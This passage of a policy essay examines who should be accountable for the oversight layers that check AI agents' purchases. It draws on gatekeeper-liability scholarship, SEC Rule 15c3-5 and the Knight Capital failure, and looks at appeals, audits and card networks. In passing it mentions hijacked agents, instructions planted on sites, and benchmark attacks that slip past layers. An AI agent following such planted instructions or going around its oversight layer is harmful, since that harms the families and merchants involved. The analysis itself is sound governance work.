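Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block bad calls and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An enforcement-layer operator that pays for the harmful actions it misses has a strong reason to look for them, but it also has a reason to block too much, unless its customers can make it pay for the good purchases it stops.

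## Who is accountable for the layer itself?

The company that runs an enforcement layer helps decide whether the family gets its hotel room, and the family may not know the layer exists.

Four powers determine who controls a layer: writing the policy, changing a risk tag, overriding a refusal and reading the records. The table shows who would probably hold these powers if no contract or regulation assigned them to someone else.

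| Operator | Policy and tags | Overriding a refusal | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Developer, within limits the user sets | Developer, or the user where the developer allows it | Developer |
| Card network | Network, through its rules for banks and agent platforms | Network for its own rules, issuer for its own declines | Network and banks, each with part of the story |
| Merchant's side | Merchant, often with its payment service provider's fraud tools | Merchant, for its own shop only | Merchant and provider |
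| Independent firm | Firm writes the tags, and the customer that pays it chooses the policy | That customer | Firm, on whatever terms the contract sets |

An independent firm's paying customer is usually a developer or a travel site, not the family. A hotel that the firm wrongly tags as risky may have no contract with anyone who can correct the tag.

### What operators earn from a yes or a no

Suppose an operator collects 1% of each completed sale. It earns $4.10 if it allows the $410 hotel booking and nothing if it refuses. If it never pays for mistakes, it earns the most by allowing every sale. Card networks and payment firms also earn fees on completed payments, although fraud and disputes cost them money.

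Paid placement creates a subtler problem. If a hotel pays an agent platform for bookings, the platform has a reason to design its layer to give that hotel a mild tag or skip the question about refunds. Chan and colleagues doubt that the market will supply enough oversight on its own. They point to social media companies, which have not given users fine control over sensational content, perhaps because that content brings in advertising revenue.

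A merchant that sells advertising or has its own shopping assistant can gain from blocking rival agents, and may want to call the block a security measure. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of when platforms should have to admit users' agents, lists this among the things a platform should be accountable for.

An independent firm has no stake in the sale itself, but it can lose a developer's business by blocking too many purchases. Charging a flat fee for each check, whatever the result, would remove the reward for approving purchases, but it would not give the firm a reason to judge them accurately.

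### When should the law make a gatekeeper pay?

Legal scholars studied this problem long before AI agents could make purchases. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to approve a client's fraudulent accounts. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing this liability. The table applies them to a criminal's fake hotel and to a legitimate agent that books a non-refundable room without asking.

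| Kraakman's condition | Fake hotel | Unwanted non-refundable room |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter | Probably met, since the criminal may be anonymous or abroad | Not met, since nobody meant to do wrong and the agent's provider is easy to find |
| Missing or inadequate private incentives to stop it | Met if the operator earns from sales and pays for no losses | Met on the same terms |
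| A gatekeeper that can and will stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has | Doubtful | Met only if the layer receives the refund terms and the agent can't go around it |
| Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost | Met for known fakes, but harder for a new and convincing one | Met if the hotel states its terms clearly |

In the fake hotel case, the layer's weakest point is its reliability. RATION, one of the better layers in published tests, still let through 19.2% of one benchmark's travel attacks. A dishonest developer could also leave a strict operator for a lenient one. A card network is much harder to avoid, at least for card payments, but it doesn't receive most of what the agent read before choosing the hotel.

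Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, which here are the shoppers and hotels whose bookings the layer wrongly stops.

For an honest mistake, holding the agent's provider directly liable is usually simpler. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) makes a similar argument about corporate wrongdoing. Gatekeeper liability supplements direct liability, so its supporters have to show that the two together deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which is very hard. The case for holding a layer operator liable is stronger when the criminal is out of reach and the operator skipped a check that would have worked.

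In *What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters* (2010), MacCarthy, a former Visa executive, argues that efficiency does not require the law to assign liability when the injured party and the intermediary can easily negotiate. The jeweller Tiffany, for example, wanted eBay to screen sellers for counterfeits and sued when eBay would not. MacCarthy notes that Tiffany could have offered to pay for the screening, and takes the lack of a deal as a sign that screening would have cost more than it was worth to Tiffany.

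A travel site and a layer operator can bargain in this way over who pays for missed refund terms, but a family booking one room can't, and may not know whom to bargain with. The argument for a legal rule is therefore much stronger for consumers than for businesses. MacCarthy also rejects the idea that liability should simply fall on whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply, because fairness and wider costs matter too. Even if an operator could check refund terms more cheaply than a hotel could display them, letting the hotel hide them may be unfair.

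### Would liability make operators refuse too much?

Making an operator liable for the full loss could lead it to refuse purchases that are worth the risk to the customer. In the earlier example, a good purchase was worth $60 to the family and a wrong one lost $410. If the layer can only allow or refuse a booking, the family does better when it allows those with a chance of error below about 12.8%. An operator that earns $4.10 per sale and owes the full $410 for each mistake will refuse above about 1%. It will therefore refuse a hotel with a 2% chance of error, even though the family would gain from the booking on average.

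The operator refuses too often because it pays for bad purchases but not for the good ones it blocks. If it also owed the family $60 for each good purchase it refused, it would allow bookings with up to about a 13.6% chance of error, close to the family's own threshold. But nobody could easily prove that a room was worth $60 more than its price.

A negligence rule, under which the operator pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, is more workable. Zittrain cites legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's argument that strict liability, which applies even to a careful gatekeeper, would make online gatekeepers too cautious. Under a negligence rule, an operator that checked the refund terms properly would owe nothing if the booking still went wrong, so it would have little to gain by refusing the booking.

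The duty can be specific. MacCarthy describes a Minnesota law that makes merchants reimburse banks after a data breach if they kept card security codes longer than the law allows. A similar rule could make a layer's operator liable for failing to compare the final price with the approved one, or for releasing the same payment twice. These checks take little effort, and a court could tell from the records whether the operator ran them.

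Liability should also not depend on whether a company chose to run a layer. Zittrain recounts two early cases about defamatory posts on online services. In 1991 CompuServe escaped liability because the court believed it could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 a court held Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers because it did screen, and acknowledged that Prodigy might want to screen less as a result. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision. If only companies with a layer could owe money for a bad purchase, some would choose not to run one. It would be better to attach liability to a role that somebody has to fill, such as releasing the payment token.

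An operator might still send every purchase to the user so that it can blame the user for approving them. Approval should protect the operator only if the request showed the terms that mattered. The standard of care could also discourage specialization. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which proposes liability for those who design, deploy and supervise agents, points out that large developers could avoid building agents for one field if those agents were held to a higher standard. A layer built only for travel bookings might face the same problem.

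### A precedent from the stock market

US securities regulation already requires a checkpoint between automated decisions and irreversible transactions. Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers with market access, meaning those that can send orders straight to an exchange or similar trading venue. Some brokers had let customers send orders through their connection without any filter, a practice known as "naked" access. When the SEC proposed the rule, it said the rule would end naked access by requiring brokers to run automated checks before each order reached the market.

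The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to have checks that stop orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, fall outside a sensible price or size, or look like duplicates. With limited exceptions, these checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control".

The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives its staff's views, explains what this means in practice:

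- **Limits.** Only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day, and it should be able to show why it chose the limit.
- **Outside software.** The broker may use another company's tools if that company is independent of the customer whose orders they check. The broker has to investigate the tools itself and can't rely on the seller's assurances.
- **Independence.** Separate ownership isn't enough if the seller has a business relationship with the customer that could interfere with the checks.
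- **Delegation.** The broker may hand some regulatory checks to another broker that knows the final customer better, but only by written contract, and it remains ultimately responsible for them.
- **Review.** The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

For agent purchases, the firm that releases the payment token is the closest match to the broker. It could buy risk tags from a specialist, but it would still be accountable for the decision. A specialist that depended on the agent's developer for most of its income might not count as independent.

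Brokers have not always complied with the rule. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes firms that relied on vendors' tools without investigating or understanding them. Some let a trading venue set their financial limits. A travel site that buys a layer and never examines its settings would make the same mistake.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

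Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's software sent millions of unwanted orders on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The trouble began in Knight's router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signaled to this code when an order was complete, without retesting the code.

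In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a flag that had once switched on the old code. When 212 small customer orders carrying that flag reached the eighth server, the old code began sending orders to the market and could not detect when to stop.

Knight had several chances to catch the problem. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the old code, but nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but neither that limit nor Knight's main risk monitor was connected to anything that could block an order. Technicians then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too.

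The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of the loss, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

Knight checked for mistaken orders before they reached the router, but nothing compared the orders leaving the router with the ones that had entered it. A purchase layer could have the same gap if it approves one $410 booking and passes it to software that retries failed payments. If that software malfunctions, it could book the room a hundred times with no further check. At least one check therefore has to come after the last program that can change or repeat a payment, and the spending limit has to be able to stop that program.

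Knight's reviews had also looked mainly at whether existing controls worked, not at which were missing. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it fixed only that problem. An operator that responds to one fake hotel by adding its name to a blocklist is doing much the same.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Knight lost its own money, whereas an operator that allows a bad hotel booking often loses nothing and so has less reason to be careful. But Knight's losses also show that having money at stake doesn't guarantee good controls.

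A broker's software can detect orders that are duplicates or exceed a limit. Similar checks work for a family's budget, but no threshold will show that a hotel is wrong for the children. A law modelled on Rule 15c3-5 would therefore work much better for totals, prices, payees and repeat payments than for judgements about what a user wanted.

Exchanges also accept orders only through their members and subscribers, so the regulator knows where to put the check. An agent, however, can pay by card, bank transfer or stablecoin, and it can send a passport number without paying anyone. If the rule covered only cards, developers might switch their agents to another payment method.

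### Tracing an action to someone who can answer for it

Several companies could contribute to the family's unwanted booking. The hotel describes its terms vaguely, a specialist firm tags the room as low-risk, the developer's software doesn't prompt the user, and the wallet releases the token. Each company can blame another, and the family has to work out which one to pursue.

Chan and colleagues propose dealing with problems like this through agent infrastructure, their term for shared systems outside the agent, which has three functions.

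| Function | Examples | Use on the family's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute actions | Link an agent to a person or company, certify its properties, give each running copy an ID | The hotel can find out which company's agent booked the room |
| Shape interactions | Separate channels for agents, oversight layers | During an attack, the hotel can close its agent channel and keep its website open to people |
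| Remedy harm | Incident reports, ways to reverse actions | The hotel reports a hijacked agent, and the parties cancel its bookings |

An ID could also link a specialist hotel agent to the travel agent that hired it. Incident reports are important because a developer can't always see what its agent does to others, and the hotel may be the first to notice a problem. Some of these systems are useful only if many companies adopt them. An ID doesn't help until a hotel recognises it, whereas an oversight layer can protect its first user.

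Chan and colleagues also warn that easy reversals might make users and developers less careful, and that merchants may dislike orders that someone can undo. A flawed system can also be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide, because networks couldn't verify one another's routing claims. Networks have still been slow to adopt a routing system that allows such verification. A weak registry of shopping agents could last just as long.

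Identifying the company behind an agent doesn't settle whether that company should pay. *Delegation Rights* proposes a division: the agent's provider answers for actions outside the agent's permission and for missing logs, the platform for ignoring valid credentials, and the account holder for knowingly overriding required warnings. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes software that checks each action before the agent takes it and records it against a legal person. The record would outlast any temporary sub-agent, so a company couldn't escape blame by pointing to a program that no longer exists.

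Even a clear division of responsibility leaves the family with several companies to investigate. Rule 15c3-5 avoids this by keeping one broker responsible, even for work it outsources. Credit card issuers already handle disputes in a similar way when a hotel fails to provide a cardholder's room. For agent purchases, the firm that released the payment token could handle the family's complaint first, then recover the money from the hotel, the developer or the tagging firm under its contracts with them.

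### Appeals for people the layer blocks

A wrong refusal can do more harm to a business than to a shopper. A shopper can book another hotel, but a small hotel mistakenly tagged "high risk" might lose every booking that passes through the layer's operator. A developer that loses its registration might lose all its paying users.

*Delegation Rights* would hold platforms accountable for arbitrary exclusion and for refusals without logged reasons. For an appeal to work, the hotel also has to learn that the layer refused its bookings, see the main reason, and be able to send evidence to someone other than the person who set the tag. It needs an answer within days, since a court would take too long to save a summer's bookings. The operator can withhold details that would help an attacker, such as the exact score that triggers a block, and still tell the hotel that its address failed verification.

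Overrides need similar care. If a large hotel chain can get a tag changed with a phone call, the layer will protect users less from that chain than from its smaller rivals. FINRA expects brokers to record why they adjusted a limit and to make sure temporary changes expire. A layer operator could do the same for every changed tag, and also record who asked for the change.

### Audits and private records

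An outside auditor could find out whether an operator favours merchants that pay it, but the auditor may also have conflicts of interest. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies and often carried out no checks. A separate study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because sites with the most to hide benefited most from being certified.

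The Knight order contains a better model. Knight had to pay for an independent consultant but couldn't dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's approval. The consultant had to send its report to Knight and the SEC at the same time. If Knight and the consultant couldn't agree on an alternative to a recommendation, Knight had to follow the original recommendation. The consultant could do no other work for Knight during the job or for two years afterwards.

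For a purchase layer, the auditor should submit both fake hotels and legitimate ones, because a test that looked only at missed attacks would reward an operator for refusing everything. The auditor should also compare the tags of merchants that pay the operator with those of similar merchants that don't, and count how many appeals succeed.

Audits and disputes require detailed records, which create a risk. A log of the family's trip shows when their home will be empty and, if carelessly kept, may contain their passport numbers. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records could help attackers pick valuable targets and learn which sites an agent visits, so that they know where to plant instructions. They suggest, as one safeguard, a trusted intermediary that holds users' identities and reveals them only when necessary, such as for legal action.

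The operator can also store less. A log can prove which passport details the agent tried to send if it records the type of data, the recipient and a keyed hash, without the passport number itself. The family should be able to see the whole record of its trip, the hotel only its own booking, and the auditor a sample of records without names. The operator shouldn't be able to use any of this data to sell advertising.

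### A few networks that decide who may trade

A developer that dislikes an independent layer can choose another, but it has far fewer choices among card networks. If Visa and Mastercard both refused to register its agent, its users could not pay through either network's agent programme, which would rule out many purchases.

Card networks have long used this kind of power against illegal trade. MacCarthy describes how they acted against online gambling, child abuse images and unlawful drug sales, and concludes that payment companies can control specific illegal activities on the internet. The networks also act in cases where the law does not make them liable. They ran a programme to handle complaints about copyright infringement on their systems, even though a US appeals court held that they were not liable for it.

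This is useful against fake hotels, but a network that acts under its own contracts may not have to give reasons or a hearing, as a public regulator would. *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of companies that governments make responsible for policing other companies, warns that a badly designed system creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". Chan and colleagues add that a dominant company may benefit from an ID system that doesn't recognise its competitors' IDs. A mistaken refusal would be less likely to shut a developer out of the market if networks accepted one another's registrations and let developers appeal to someone outside the network.

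### Official rules and standards by late 2026

The most specific requirements for agent purchases come from industry. Visa's rules for agent platforms already apply, while AP2's mandate checks and EMVCo's shared record of what the user authorised are not yet final. AP2 and the EMVCo record would make it easier to prove that an operator allowed something the user had forbidden. But a shared record does not by itself give a wrongly blocked hotel anyone to appeal to.

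Public law applies to layer operators mostly through older duties. The US rules on payment errors and the European rules on strong authentication apply to banks, card issuers and other payment firms, and the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act is about hacking. An independent company that only sells risk tags may fall outside all of these.

*Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond before certification. A legislature could extend that condition to layer operators, so that a small firm with a faulty layer could still pay what it owed. The bond would have to be modest or rise with the volume of payments, because only the card networks and the biggest AI companies could afford a large fixed sum.
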